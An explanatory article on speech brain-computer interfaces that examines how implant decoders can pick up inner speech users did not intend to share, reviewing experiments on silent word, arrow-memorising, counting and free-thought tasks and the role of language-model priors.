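# Intent-reading systems that capture more than the user meant to share

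## What intent-reading systems are and how they can take in too much

An intent-reading system infers what a person wants to say or do from signals such as brain activity, gaze or behaviour. The same signals can carry things the person never chose to share, and research on speech implants has begun to measure this. In one experiment, two people with paralysis silently counted coloured shapes of a given kind in a grid on a screen, while electrodes recorded activity in their motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Nobody told them to count in words. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, later ran the recordings through a speech decoder that could output only number words, and the numbers tended to rise as the count went on. Since the decoder could output nothing else, only the rising order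 suggests that it picked up the silent count.

The electrodes belonged to a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity and turns it into text, speech or commands. The decoder is the trained model that maps the recorded signals to words, commands or other content. Most speech BCIs work from attempted speech, in which the user tries to speak, whether or not the muscles respond. Someone who mouths words without voicing them is still attempting speech. In inner speech, the user says the words silently in the mind without trying to move. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of the field, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) point out that "speech" may mean overt, attempted, mouthed, imagined or internally planned speech, and that studies are hard to compare unless they specify which.

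Unintended capture means recording, inferring or outputting something the user did not choose to express. The usual defence is a gate, which is any mechanism, such as a push-to-talk button, that lets a system act only on signals the user meant for it. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a home BCI with an explicit gate for cursor control, which the man who uses it turns on by looking at an on-screen switch. The speech decoder runs continuously and detects his attempted speech automatically, so it has to act as its own gate by distinguishing attempted speech from everything else.

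### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a speech decoder by its word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. Suppose a user tries to say "could you ask my sister to call me after lunch" and the screen shows "could you please ask my mister to call after lunch". The decoder has inserted "please", substituted "mister" for "sister" and dropped "me". The correct sentence has ten words, so three errors give a WER of 30%.

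The rate can exceed 100% because a decoder can insert any number of extra words. Kunz and colleagues give the example of a decoder that outputs the right sentence five times in a row, which scores 400%. For a whole test, they add up the errors across all sentences and divide by the total number of words, so that a few very short sentences cannot distort the result.

Calculating WER requires a correct sentence to compare against, so in most tests the user copies text from a screen. WER counts every wrong word equally, whether the error is trivial or changes who is supposed to call. It also doesn't measure unintended capture, since a decoder could get every prompted sentence right, print a stray thought between prompts, and still have a WER of zero.

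### When a signal carries more than the message

A simple model makes the problem more exact. Call the recorded signal S. It carries an intended message M, which the user has chosen to convey, and it may also carry private content Z, which the user has not. A leak is possible whenever S tells us something about Z beyond what M tells us. In the notation of information theory:

I(S; Z | M) > 0

The letter I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given that we know". The whole expression is the information the signal gives about the private content once we know the message. It equals the uncertainty about Z when we know only M, minus the uncertainty about Z when we know both M and S.

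Suppose a user asks for a glass of water while thinking of one of four friends, each equally likely. The request gives no clue which friend, so the uncertainty is two bits, the amount needed to pick one option out of four. The signal leaks one bit if it narrows the choice to two equally likely friends, and nothing if all four remain equally likely.

The model sets the message aside because messages reveal private things too, but a user who says "my back hurts" has chosen to disclose the pain. In the counting experiment, participants tried to say the total at the end of each trial, so the total was M and the running count before it was Z. The recordings gave some indication of whether participants counted in words and which number they had reached at a given moment, which an observer could not learn just from knowing that someone counted to fourteen.

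Knowing what the user meant to say can even make private content easier to read. Card and colleagues found that fatigue affected how accurately their system decoded the user's sentences. The pattern of errors therefore probably reveals something about how tired he is, but only someone who knows what he meant to say can spot the errors.

The formula treats all bits alike, so one bit about a sum in arithmetic counts as much as one bit about a diagnosis. A value above zero means only that the information is present. Whether anyone can extract it depends on the decoder, the amount of training data and the quality of the recording.

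A decoder that works from S alone cannot put more information about Z into its output than S contained, but it can put in much less. The output can therefore reveal nothing about Z even when the recording does. A gate that keeps words off the screen changes what a listener learns but does not alter the stored signal.

### Three failures, and ordinary misreading

The most visible failure is that a user's private thoughts appear on the screen or in the synthetic voice. The user can at least notice this and object, though perhaps too late. There are many opportunities for this to happen when a system is on all day, and the home BCI that Card and colleagues describe ran for up to 19 hours at a stretch. Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thinking, so for now the risk concerns fragments such as numbers.

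Private content can also stay recoverable from stored signals, even if the output never showed it. The counting result, for example, came from recordings that the team decoded afterwards. In the home study, the researchers saved the data from every session and used it to train later decoders, except when the user had switched on a "privacy mode". According to the supplement to Card and colleagues' paper, the researchers added that mode on day 462 after surgery. The user had been using the system at home without researchers present since day 281. Better decoders can also extract more information from old recordings. Around day 600, the team replaced its decoder with a more accurate one trained on recordings from earlier sessions.

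The remaining failure is that a system infers private content before the user is aware of it. No gate that depends on the user's decision can prevent this, because people cannot decide to withhold something they do not yet know. The evidence for this in speech BCIs is thin. The closest comes from Paradromics (2026), which makes a fully implanted BCI. The company reports distinct patterns of neural activity when its first participant listens, prepares to speak, attempts speech and imagines speech, and it wants to study the activity that precedes outward communication. But people who rehearse a sentence before saying it generally know that they are doing so. Reading that rehearsal would be a serious exposure of unspoken content, but the speaker would already be aware of that content. Assistants that estimate what people want from what they do may come closer to inferring something before the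 user is aware of it.

All three differ from ordinary misreading, where the system reports something the user never thought. Misreading is common. The home user rated his sentences as he went, and the decoder got 53.3% of 183,060 sentences completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 12.9% himself and marked 26.1% as mostly correct. The remaining sentences, nearly 8% or about 14,000, were wrong, including one in which the decoder had him ask for "access to the premium waters for the anna doll".

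Such sentences can sound fluent because a speech BCI combines the neural evidence with a language prior, a language model's estimate of which words are likely. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that a strong language model can produce fluent text that the neural evidence barely constrains, which obscures what the user meant. The home user noticed this reliance on the language model. He cited sentences of about three words or less as evidence that the decoder "will work much better with more context", though he blamed most of the completely wrong sentences on his own "obsession about trying to get the exact right word".

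A listener who hears an odd sentence cannot tell whether the user thought it or the decoder made it up. Either mistake does harm, since a leak exposes the user and a misreading attributes to them a thought they never had. Kunz and colleagues also asked participants to think freely about various prompts, but chose not to publish the decoded text, partly because they could not be sure that it represented what the participants had thought.

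Progress on misreading does not automatically bring progress on leaks of private content, or vice versa. Better electrodes and decoders should reduce misreading, since the system has more evidence and needs to guess less. But the same improvements make more private content available to leak unless somebody also gates the decoder or trains it to ignore that content.

### Who uses speech BCIs

Speech BCIs are for people who can no longer speak intelligibly but whose thinking remains largely intact. Many have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Others have had a brainstem stroke or a spinal cord injury.

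The technology has improved quickly. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded the attempted speech of Pat Bennett, a woman with ALS, at 62 words a minute, more than three times the previous record for communication through a BCI (Stanford Medicine, 2023). With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the word error rate was 23.8%, or almost one word in four, according to 江流川 (2026) in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, a comparison of the leading teams. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports that a later system at the University of California, Davis, used by a man in his forties with ALS, reached 90.2% word accuracy with the same size of vocabulary on its second day of use and later sustained 97.5%.

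He is the home user whom Card and colleagues followed. They report that he used the BCI for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months with no researcher present, averaging 56 words a minute. With his earlier device, a head-steered mouse, he typed about six words a minute. He has kept a full-time job. His care partners connect the equipment each morning, which takes around 20 minutes. The newest decoder got 99.2% of words right in copying tests, but it was not consistently that accurate in his everyday conversation. Wires still connect his skull to a cart of computers, and the equipment is too bulky to take out of the house.

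The Davis researchers have since worked on turning brain signals directly into a voice, without first converting them to text. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that listeners could make out 94% of the words, and that a second user, a trained singer, produced a musical scale. The 94% comes from a reanalysis of recordings, so it still needs testing in real time.

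Companies have also entered the field. The first participant with a Paradromics implant began choosing her own words in 2026 and used the system to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, runs a speech trial called VOICE. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) describes the trial's third participant. In October, Neuralink announced that one participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8%, or about one error in every 17 words. It has not said what kind of test produced those figures.

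Together, these projects involve only about ten users. They are also early trials that were not designed to study unintended capture. Neuralink plans to enrol roughly six people, and 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) gives the trial's main measure as harm from the device or the surgery within twelve months, with speech performance second. Neither measure would show whether a private thought had reached the screen. Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that the next generation of speech BCIs should be evaluated on their safeguards against unintended decoding, as well as on accuracy and speed.

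## How speech decoders turn brain activity into words, and why they respond to silent speech

Most speech decoders first estimate which sounds a person is trying to make, then look for words that fit those sounds. Kunz and colleagues used this approach with three people with paralysis, T12, T15 and T16. A fourth, T17, took part only in their single-word tests. T16 had a brainstem stroke, and the other three have ALS. T17 can move only his eyes, while the others can make some sounds but cannot speak intelligibly. T15 is also the home user Card and colleagues followed.

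### From voltage to words

Surgeons inserted arrays of 64 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, into the precentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that controls movement. Participant T12 had two arrays there, T15 and T16 had four each, and T17 had six. When a neuron near an electrode fires, the voltage briefly spikes. The system samples the voltage 30,000 times a second, filters out slow fluctuations and divides the result into bins of 10 or 20 milliseconds.

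For each electrode and each bin, the system calculates two numbers. The first is the count of threshold crossings, or how often the voltage passed a set level well outside its normal range. This roughly indicates how many times nearby neurons fired. The second is spike-band power, the sum of the squared voltages in the bin, which measures the overall strength of the fast activity. An array of 64 electrodes therefore produces 128 numbers per bin. Firing rates drift over a session for reasons unrelated to speech, so the researchers subtract each electrode's average for each block of trials.

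To decode sentences, the system feeds these numbers into a recurrent neural network, a model that reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Every 80 milliseconds, the network outputs a probability for each of 39 phonemes, the basic sounds of English, and one for silence.

This network is hard to train because the participants cannot speak intelligibly, so no audio recording shows when each phoneme occurred. The researchers know only which sentence was on the screen. They use connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities of every timing that would produce the sentence's phonemes in order. Training raises that total, and the network learns the timing without labels.

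A language model then assembles the phonemes into words. Kunz and colleagues used an n-gram model, which estimates how likely a word is from the few words before it, together with a pronouncing dictionary of 125,000 words. For T15, a larger language model also re-ranked the candidate sentences at the end. The winning sentence appears on the screen and a synthetic voice reads it out. In simplified form, the decoder looks for the sentence W that maximises:

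log P(signal | W) + λ log P(W)

The first term measures how well the brain activity fits the sentence. The second, the language prior, depends only on how common such sentences are in ordinary text, and λ sets its weight.

Neither term depends on whether the user was trying to speak. The network can output silence, which keeps words off the screen, but it learns when to do that from its training data. If the data contain only attempted speech, the network has had no examples of inner speech to treat as silence.

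### Why silent words do not move the mouth

Whether such a network responds to inner speech depends on how the brain represents inner speech. Kunz and colleagues considered two hypotheses, which are easiest to picture if we treat the 128 numbers from an array as the coordinates of a point that moves in a different direction for each word.

Under the first hypothesis, inner speech and attempted speech occupy separate subspaces. Silent words would change neural activity in directions at right angles to those that drive the muscles, so the mouth stays still. Neuroscientists have found a similar arrangement in the motor cortex for arm movements. This separation would help protect privacy, because a decoder trained on attempted speech would not have learned to read the directions that carry silent words.

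Under the second hypothesis, a silent word produces the same pattern of brain activity as an attempted one, but more weakly, and the muscles respond only when the activity passes some threshold. A decoder trained on attempted speech would then receive a weaker version of its usual input whenever the user thought in words.

To find out which was right, the researchers chose seven one-syllable words, including "ban", "though" and "were", that shared no phonemes and took about the same time to say. Participants attempted to say the words aloud, mouthed them, listened to them and read them silently. They also said them in inner speech in three ways: imagining the movements of speaking, imagining the sound in the first person, and imagining it in the third person. In the speaking and imagining conditions, the word disappeared from the screen before the participant began. The researchers then used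 a simple classifier to predict the word from half a second of brain activity. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

For T12, the classifier identified 97.9% of words when she attempted to say them aloud and 72.6% when she imagined the movements. In three of the four participants, arrays in the lower part of a region called area 6v gave results above chance in all seven conditions. Listening sometimes produced the clearest signal. Using T16's array, the classifier identified 92.1% of the words she heard, compared with 80.0% of those she attempted to say aloud. With arrays in some other places, including the area that controls the hand, the classifier could identify words in only some conditions or in none.

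These scores are compatible with both hypotheses, since the researchers trained a separate classifier for each condition. Comparing the patterns themselves gives better evidence. Kunz and colleagues correlated the average activity for each word in one condition with the activity for the same word in the others. The correlations were high across speaking, imagining, listening and reading, except in one of T17's arrays. The relationships between words were also similar across conditions. For example, the patterns for "though" and "were" consistently resembled each other, while those for "though" and "ban" were consistently opposed.

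The patterns differed mainly in size. When T12 imagined the movements of speaking, the distances between her word patterns were about 52% as large as when she attempted to speak aloud. Mouth movement alone cannot explain the difference, because T17's attempted speech also produced larger patterns than his inner speech, and his mouth does not move in either case.

Other recent work also suggests that inner speech is a matter of degree. *Mu rhythm motor–auditory delay in imagined speech mirrors overt speech timing* describes recordings from the jaw and lip muscles of one participant who said syllables aloud and then imagined saying them. The muscles showed some activity in both cases, but about ten times as much during real speech. According to the full title of *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, activity in these areas rises with "the subjective loudness of inner speech".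 If so, people with a loud inner voice may be the most exposed, though nobody has tested this with a speech BCI.

The evidence for a shared code is strong, but it doesn't establish that a threshold keeps the mouth still. Kunz and colleagues also suggest that areas further along the pathway to the muscles might block the movement. Or the brain might use a separate signal, such as the motor-intent dimension, a direction in neural activity that separates attempted speech from inner speech of the same words. The first seven-word test could not have revealed such a signal, because the researchers recorded each condition in its own block and subtracted each block's average, which removes any constant difference between conditions.

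The brain activity behind attempted speech also overlaps with that of listening and reading, but this has had less attention than the overlap with inner speech. In principle, a decoder could pick up words from a conversation in the same room or from the newspaper the user is reading. Some of those words would come from other people who have not agreed to have them decoded.

### Decoding sentences that people were asked to imagine

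Conversation takes more than single words, so Kunz and colleagues also built a BCI that decoded whole sentences of inner speech in real time. Participants saw a sentence and said it silently at their own pace, using the kind of inner speech that felt most consistent to them. In the later sessions, T15 imagined moving his mouth and hearing a well-known actor's voice come out.

With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was 24% for T12, 14% for T15 and 33% for T16. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which only T15 and T16 tried, the rate ranged from 26% to 54% depending on the session. All three participants preferred inner speech to attempted speech because it took less effort and looked more natural.

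The Scientist's *Brain-Computer Interface Lets Users Communicate Using Thoughts* reported 74% accuracy with the large vocabulary. That figure comes from the best session, which had a 26% error rate. The worst session had a 54% error rate, or 46% accuracy. Even the best result is uncertain, because no large-vocabulary session had more than 29 test sentences. The 95% confidence interval for the best session's error rate is 15.5% to 32.3%.

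The test conditions also favoured the decoders. The large-vocabulary decoders kept retraining during the test, and T16's decoder used the correct sentence as feedback after each attempt. That feedback would not be available for someone thinking freely. T16's prompt also appeared on the screen while she imagined saying it, so her silent reading may have helped the decoder.

To compare the two kinds of speech fairly, the researchers recorded the same sentences as both attempted and inner speech. Decoders trained and tested on attempted speech did better than those for inner speech in T15 and T16. In T12, the two did about equally well, at least in that small test.

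Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder only on attempted speech, then ran it on recordings of inner speech, using the 50-word vocabulary. It decoded the silent sentences better than chance for all three participants. This is the most important result for unintended capture because the leading speech BCIs are also trained only on attempted speech, so they could respond to silent words without being designed to.

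A decoder can do better than chance here and still produce unreadable text. The researchers measured chance by shuffling the decoder's sentences among the prompts, so any reliable relation between the output and the right sentence is enough to pass. For T12, the decoder produced far more words than she had imagined saying, many of them duplicates, and her error rate was much higher than the others'. Kunz and colleagues also point out that an earlier attempted-speech BCI had high specificity without any special training, meaning it rarely produced words when the user was not trying to speak.

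Frank Willett, the study's senior author, told Goldman (2025), in *Study of promising speech-enabling interface offers hope for restoring communication*, that current BCIs lack the resolution to decode unconstrained inner speech accurately. Any inner speech decoded by accident would therefore probably be garbled. This is reasonable for the systems he was describing, but it depends on the quality of the recording and the decoder, and his group is trying to improve both.

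### Other brain areas and other sensors

Willett also told Goldman that his group wants to look outside the motor cortex, where signals of imagined speech may be clearer. Wandelt, Bjånes and colleagues (2024), in *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, had already found such signals in an area further back in the brain that helps process the sounds of words. Their two participants had tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) but could still speak. Each participant saw or heard a word, waited, said it silently, waited again and then said it aloud. The eight words included "python", "cowboy" and two made-up ones, "nifzig" and "bindip".

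In real time, the decoder identified the silent word 79% of the time for the first participant, once it had 16 to 20 examples of each word. For the second, it was right 23% of the time, mostly on "spoon" and "swimming". Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The second participant had far fewer neurons that responded differently to different words. How much inner speech an implant picks up seems to depend heavily on the person and on exactly where the electrodes are.

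The made-up words were as easy to tell apart as the real ones in the first participant's brain activity, which suggests the neurons were responding at least partly to sound. Wandelt and colleagues also recorded from an area that registers sensation from the body. It was active when participants spoke aloud but not during inner speech, so hidden mouth movements probably do not explain the results.

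In the first participant, the researchers again found a shared code. A classifier trained on silent words worked about as well on words spoken aloud and on words the participant had just read. Between 82% and 85% of the neurons that responded to particular words in inner speech also did so in spoken speech. The classifier did much worse on words the participant heard, whereas listening gave some of the strongest results in the motor cortex. These participants can speak, so the overlap between inner and spoken words does not depend on years of paralysis. Electrodes moved from the motor cortex to this area would still record inner speech, and might record more of it.

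Wandelt and colleagues' 79% can't be compared directly with the 74% from the motor cortex, because choosing one word out of eight is much easier than transcribing a sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) do not pool such scores in their survey of the field, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, for this reason. They also note that in every test of this kind it is difficult to separate the inner speech from the cue that prompted it. Wandelt and colleagues put a delay between the two and found that words were easier to identify during inner speech than during the delay, so it is unlikely that they were just decoding a lingering response to the cue.

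Results are much weaker with electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes on the surface of the brain. This avoids pushing electrodes into the tissue, but each contact picks up the combined activity of many more neurons. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, reports that imagined speech produces smaller changes in brain activity than speaking aloud, and at fewer sites. Researchers still disagree about whether decoding imagined speech can scale beyond tightly controlled tasks. Wandelt and colleagues cite an earlier ECoG study in which a decoder choosing between two silently spoken words was right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

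Imagined speech may be hard to decode partly because decoders have looked at the wrong feature of the signal. Fast brain activity is the best guide to overt speech, but *Imagined speech can be decoded from low- and cross-frequency intracranial EEG features* found, using ECoG recordings from 13 epilepsy patients, that slower rhythms also carry information about imagined speech. A system that keeps those rhythms to improve accuracy would therefore store more private content than one that discards them.

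It can be hard to tell from surface electrodes whether someone is using inner speech at all. *Imagined speech event detection from electrocorticography and its transfer between speech modes* describes a detector that was more than 90% accurate for words people said or heard. For imagined speech, it beat chance in only 10 of 16 people and passed 75% accuracy in four. But each person contributed only a few minutes of data, so a device that recorded someone all day for months might do considerably better.

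Even sensors outside the head can pick up some information about imagined words. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The method converts a person's response to an imagined word into the response expected if they had heard it, then applies a decoder trained only on listening. It identified imagined words better than chance in people whose recordings were not used in training. The accuracy is far too low for conversation, but training the decoder on listening gets around the difficulty of collecting labelled examples of inner speech. Listening is easier to label because researchers know exactly what they played and when.

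According to *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), the results from implants settle whether inner speech can be decoded. That is hard to dispute for words and sentences that a researcher has chosen and asked someone to imagine.

### What the language prior fills in

All of the sentence results depend on a language model as well as on brain activity. Suppose a user tries to say "I need my pills" and the neural evidence favours "bills" by 60 to 40. If the language model rates "pills" as nine times as likely as "bills" in that position, the combined odds are 0.4 × 9 to 0.6 × 1, or six to one for "pills", and the system gets the sentence right. But if the neural evidence were evenly split, the decoder would still choose "pills", with more confidence, at odds of nine to one.

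Word error rates don't show how much a decoder relies on language models. Olak, Boccato and Ferrante (2026), in *Decoding the decoder*, therefore recommend looking at the phoneme error rate too, which is closer to what the system reads from the brain. They compared decoders on recordings of attempted speech from the Stanford team's 2023 study. Their own decoder had a phoneme error rate of 14.3% and a word error rate of 25.6%. A 2025 system by Li and colleagues had a slightly higher phoneme error rate, 15.34%, but a word error rate of only 5.77%. That system combined several models and relied much more heavily on language models to refine the text. Olak and colleagues also cut their own word error rate to 19.4%, without changing the phoneme output, by re-ranking candidate sentences partly on how plausible they were as English.

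As a rough estimate, if 15% of phonemes are wrong and the errors fall at random, nearly half of four-phoneme words will contain at least one error. A system that still gets about 94% of words right must be using context to correct most of the words with errors.

When users are trying to say something, they want the language model to repair the decoder's output. The repairs are usually correct because people mostly say predictable things. They are less reliable for inner speech, which produces smaller patterns with no less background noise, so the language model has to fill in more. Leaked inner speech is therefore more likely than attempted speech to be decoded into partly invented text.

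The language prior can also hide a leak, because the screen might show harmless words when the recording contains something private. If a user silently thinks of an unusual name that is missing from the dictionary, the decoder cannot print it and will instead show more common words that sound similar. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder must turn any activity that the network does not treat as silence into one of those 50 words.

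When Kunz and colleagues asked T15 and T16 to clear their minds, the decoder still produced about five words per trial on average. Clearing one's mind is difficult, so some of those words may reflect stray thoughts. Others may be noise that the language model turned into English, and the output alone does not show which words are which.

Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that decoders aimed at phonemes or other low-level features are more vulnerable to noise, while those aimed at words or meanings let the language prior dominate more easily. They suggest that systems should explicitly estimate their own uncertainty. An engineer could also rerun a suspicious passage with a weaker language prior. If the output no longer made sense, the language model had probably supplied the words.

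Such checks work best when somebody knows the right answer. Only the user could provide the right answer for a private thought, and doing so would disclose the thought. Even clear phonemes would not prove that a sentence was the user's own, because words the user had just heard or read could produce similar patterns of brain activity.

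## Experiments on silent speech that nobody asked for

In the sentence tests, participants imagined words at a researcher's request, but private thoughts arise without one. Kunz and colleagues therefore ran three tests of uninstructed inner speech, which arises during a task without anyone asking for it. Participants memorised arrows, counted shapes, or thought about a topic. As the tasks came closer to free thought, the researchers knew less about which silent words to expect, and the evidence became weaker.

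### Memorising three arrows

T12, who still has partial use of her arms, saw three arrows on a screen, each pointing up, down, left or right. After a delay the arrows disappeared, and she moved a joystick in the three directions, returning it to the centre each time. The researchers described this as a movement task and gave no instructions on how to memorise the sequence. They suspected she would silently repeat something like "up right up".

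To find out, they trained simple classifiers on two seconds of brain activity from the delay before she moved. The recordings came from i6v, the lower part of area 6v, where silent words had shown up in the single-word tests. Each classifier had to distinguish two sequences that differed in one position, such as up-right-up and down-right-up, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers did better than chance for all three positions.

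This result alone doesn't prove that T12 was using words, because the area might respond to the sight of an arrow or to the plan to move a hand. To test this, the researchers repeated the task with a single arrow. T12 saw the same symbols and made the same movements but had no sequence to remember, and the classifiers no longer beat chance.

That left the possibility that i6v keeps track of any sequence of movements, with or without words. In a second control, T12 saw a picture of three line segments and then drew it from memory with a stylus. She still had to make three movements in the right order, but she could remember them as a shape. The classifiers again did no better than chance.

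The failure to detect movement plans in i6v during the controls is useful evidence only if the method could have detected them. T12's other array, in the upper part of area 6v, records information about hand movements, and classifiers using that array did about equally well in all three tasks. The movement plans were therefore present in her motor cortex during the controls.

The researchers then changed only the mental strategy, keeping the cues and movements the same. They asked T12 to memorise some sequences in words and others as images, suppressing any silent words when she used images. She drew every sequence correctly with both strategies and said she could switch between them confidently. In i6v, the classifiers were more accurate at all three positions when she used words. This comparison is more convincing than the two controls because they also changed the pictures and the memory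 demands.

The team also trained classifiers on T12's attempts to say the direction words aloud, then tested them on the delay period, while she was using words to memorise arrows. The classifiers beat chance, so the activity resembled speech about directions. Kunz, Meschede-Krasa and colleagues (2024) had presented such a finding as evidence about the "natural use" of inner speech in an early conference abstract, *Representation of verbal thought in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. In the 2025 paper, however, the corresponding analysis uses trials in which the researchers had told T12 to use words, so it doesn't show that a decoder trained on attempted speech can pick up inner speech that nobody requested.

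The effect was weaker in T16. She is more severely paralysed, so she attempted to draw the sequences without drawing them. To save time, the researchers used only two directions and left out the single-arrow control. The classifiers beat chance only for the first arrow after the signal to move. When the researchers told her to memorise in words, accuracy for that arrow was 61% (95% confidence interval 53% to 68%).

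An accuracy of 61% on a two-way choice reveals very little. If both kinds of error are equally likely, it provides about 0.035 of the one bit needed to know which way the arrow pointed. But the information accumulates when someone repeats a thought. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 repetitions would be right about 87% of the time. A silently rehearsed door code could therefore be more exposed than a passing thought, particularly if the system stores its recordings.

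### Counting shapes

The researchers used a full speech decoder for the counting test, so it comes closer to what a BCI might do in use. Two participants, T15 and T16, silently counted coloured shapes in ten-by-ten grids. Each grid contained two shapes in two colours, and the combination they had to count, such as green circles, appeared between 10 and 20 times.

The word "uninstructed" needs some qualification, because participants were "instructed to silently count", according to the notes that Kunz and colleagues published with their data. Most people would probably take that to mean counting in words. The arrow task is a purer test because it came with no instruction about strategy.

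The team had trained the decoder on sentences that participants imagined on request and on older recordings of attempted speech. To restrict the output to numbers, the team replaced its usual language model with a unigram model limited to the words from "one" to "twenty". A unigram model rates each word independently of the words around it.

The usual model would have made the test circular, because "two, three, four" is much more common in ordinary text than "two, three, nine". If the decoder had already produced "two, three" and the brain activity fit "four" and "nine" equally well, the usual model would have selected "four". Repeated over a whole trial, such choices could turn noise into a plausible count. A unigram model doesn't favor ascending order, so a rising sequence has to come from something other than the model.

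The decoded numbers did rise, by an average of 0.48 with each further word for T15 and 0.33 for T16. In a perfect transcript of someone counting "one, two, three", they would rise by 1. The trend is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.00000001 for both), but a reader could not have relied on any single number.

The decoder might still have drifted towards larger numbers in any long recording, whatever the person was thinking. To check this, the researchers joined recordings of imagined sentences in threes, to match the average length of a counting trial, and decoded them with the same number-only model. They repeated this 1,000 times with different combinations. The decoded numbers did not tend to rise.

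Kunz and colleagues also decoded the counting trials with the ordinary large-vocabulary language model, whose output is closer to what a user would see on the screen. The decoder produced an average of 0.45 number words per counting trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, compared with 0.0 and 0.09 during imagined sentences. Counting trials lasted about three times as long as sentences, but tripling T16's figure for sentences gives only 0.27. The participants were counting to at least ten, so the decoder missed most of the numbers.

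Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, drew a stronger conclusion in Michigan Public's *These brain implants speak your mind* (2025). She said that participants could not stop the BCI from decoding the numbers, although they had not intended to share them. But the researchers did not ask participants to try to stop it, and decoded the numbers from recordings afterwards. T12's results suggest that people may be able to reduce this kind of leak for a short time if they know about it and have another way to do the task. Farahany's broader worry, that privacy safeguards assume more control over our thinking than we have, is harder to dismiss because few people could go all day without saying words in their heads.

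### Thinking about a song, a holiday or nothing

In the last test, T15 and T16 read prompts and thought about each one for as long as they liked. Some prompts called for words, such as the lyrics of the first song that came to mind. Others were autobiographical, such as the participant's morning routine, and could involve images, tastes or memories as well as words. A third kind was an instruction to clear their minds. The researchers mixed the prompts and gave no advice about how to think.

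They then ran that day's inner-speech decoder, with its usual language model, on the recordings. The table shows the average number of decoded words per trial, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Prompt | T15 | T16 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, such as song lyrics | 22.3 (12.2 to 34.8) | 9.3 (7.6 to 10.8) |
| Autobiographical, such as a morning routine | 6.7 (3.5 to 10.9) | 7.2 (5.9 to 8.7) |
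| "Clear your mind" | 5.8 (2.6 to 9.0) | 4.6 (3.6 to 5.4) |

For both participants, verbal prompts led to more words than trying to think of nothing, and differences in how long they spent on each kind of prompt did not explain this. For T15, autobiographical prompts led to hardly more words than trying to think of nothing, which makes sense if he remembered his mornings mostly in pictures. T16's results for verbal and autobiographical prompts were closer together, so she may have put more of her memories into words.

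The table counts words but doesn't show whether any were right. Most of the output was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues withheld it partly to protect the participants' privacy. They list folders for the arrow and counting tasks in their public dataset, but none for this one. Withholding the output was reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check whether, for instance, song lyrics came out more clearly than memories of a holiday.

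### Why spontaneous thoughts have no answer key

Even with the text, the decoder's accuracy would be hard to judge. Word error rate compares the output with a correct sentence, and nobody has one for a free thought. If someone succeeds in clearing their mind, the rate is undefined, because the formula divides by the number of words in the correct sentence, which is zero.

The researchers got around this by looking for something they could predict. In the arrow task, they knew which words T12 would use if she was using words. In the counting task, they didn't know which number a participant had reached at any moment, but they knew the numbers should go up. In the thinking task, they could predict only that some prompts would produce more words than others.

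The same gap makes it hard to train a decoder on spontaneous thought. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* describes the problem as circular. The ideal training data would pair brain activity with a transcript of what the person was thinking at each moment, but getting that transcript would require a mind-reading device, which couldn't be built without the transcript.

Researchers have two partial solutions, which *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025), a doctoral thesis, calls repetitive and generative inner speech. In a repetitive task, the researcher tells participants what to say silently, so the words are known but are no longer the participant's own. In a generative task, participants choose the words and report them afterwards. This keeps some of the spontaneity, but even a truthful report of having thought "I like bananas" does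 not show whether the thought came 400 or 1,500 milliseconds earlier. According to *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, that uncertainty makes decoding from scalp recordings unworkable, because the useful patterns last only tens of milliseconds. Researchers also cannot verify whether participants did the task, let their minds wander or left something out of the report.

Timing should matter less for the implants, because their decoders can learn without timing labels. But the decoders still need the right words in the right order, and people may remember the gist of a thought without its wording.

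Song lyrics might offer a better test. A researcher could let participants choose a song, ask for its title afterwards and compare the decoded text with the published lyrics. Participants might skip a line or get a word wrong, but the researcher would have an independent text to check against. Most private thought would still be untested, because there is no published text to compare it with.

A sensible-looking sentence is weak evidence that a decoder has captured a thought, because the language model can supply much of the meaning. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (Ienca, 2026) describes every decoder as "a model-mediated hypothesis about meaning". Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend that studies report whether speech was prompted or spontaneous, how uncertain the labels are, and how much of the result depends on the language model. The counting test addresses the last point well, because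 the team removed the part of the language model that could have created the effect.

### How far the results extend

These experiments show that an implant in the motor cortex can pick up traces of structured verbal thought, such as a memorised list or a running count, and that a decoder can partly recover them. Nobody has shown that a speech BCI can turn free thought into intelligible sentences. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* similarly concludes for the wider field that reliable, unconstrained communication by imagined speech "remains to be established".

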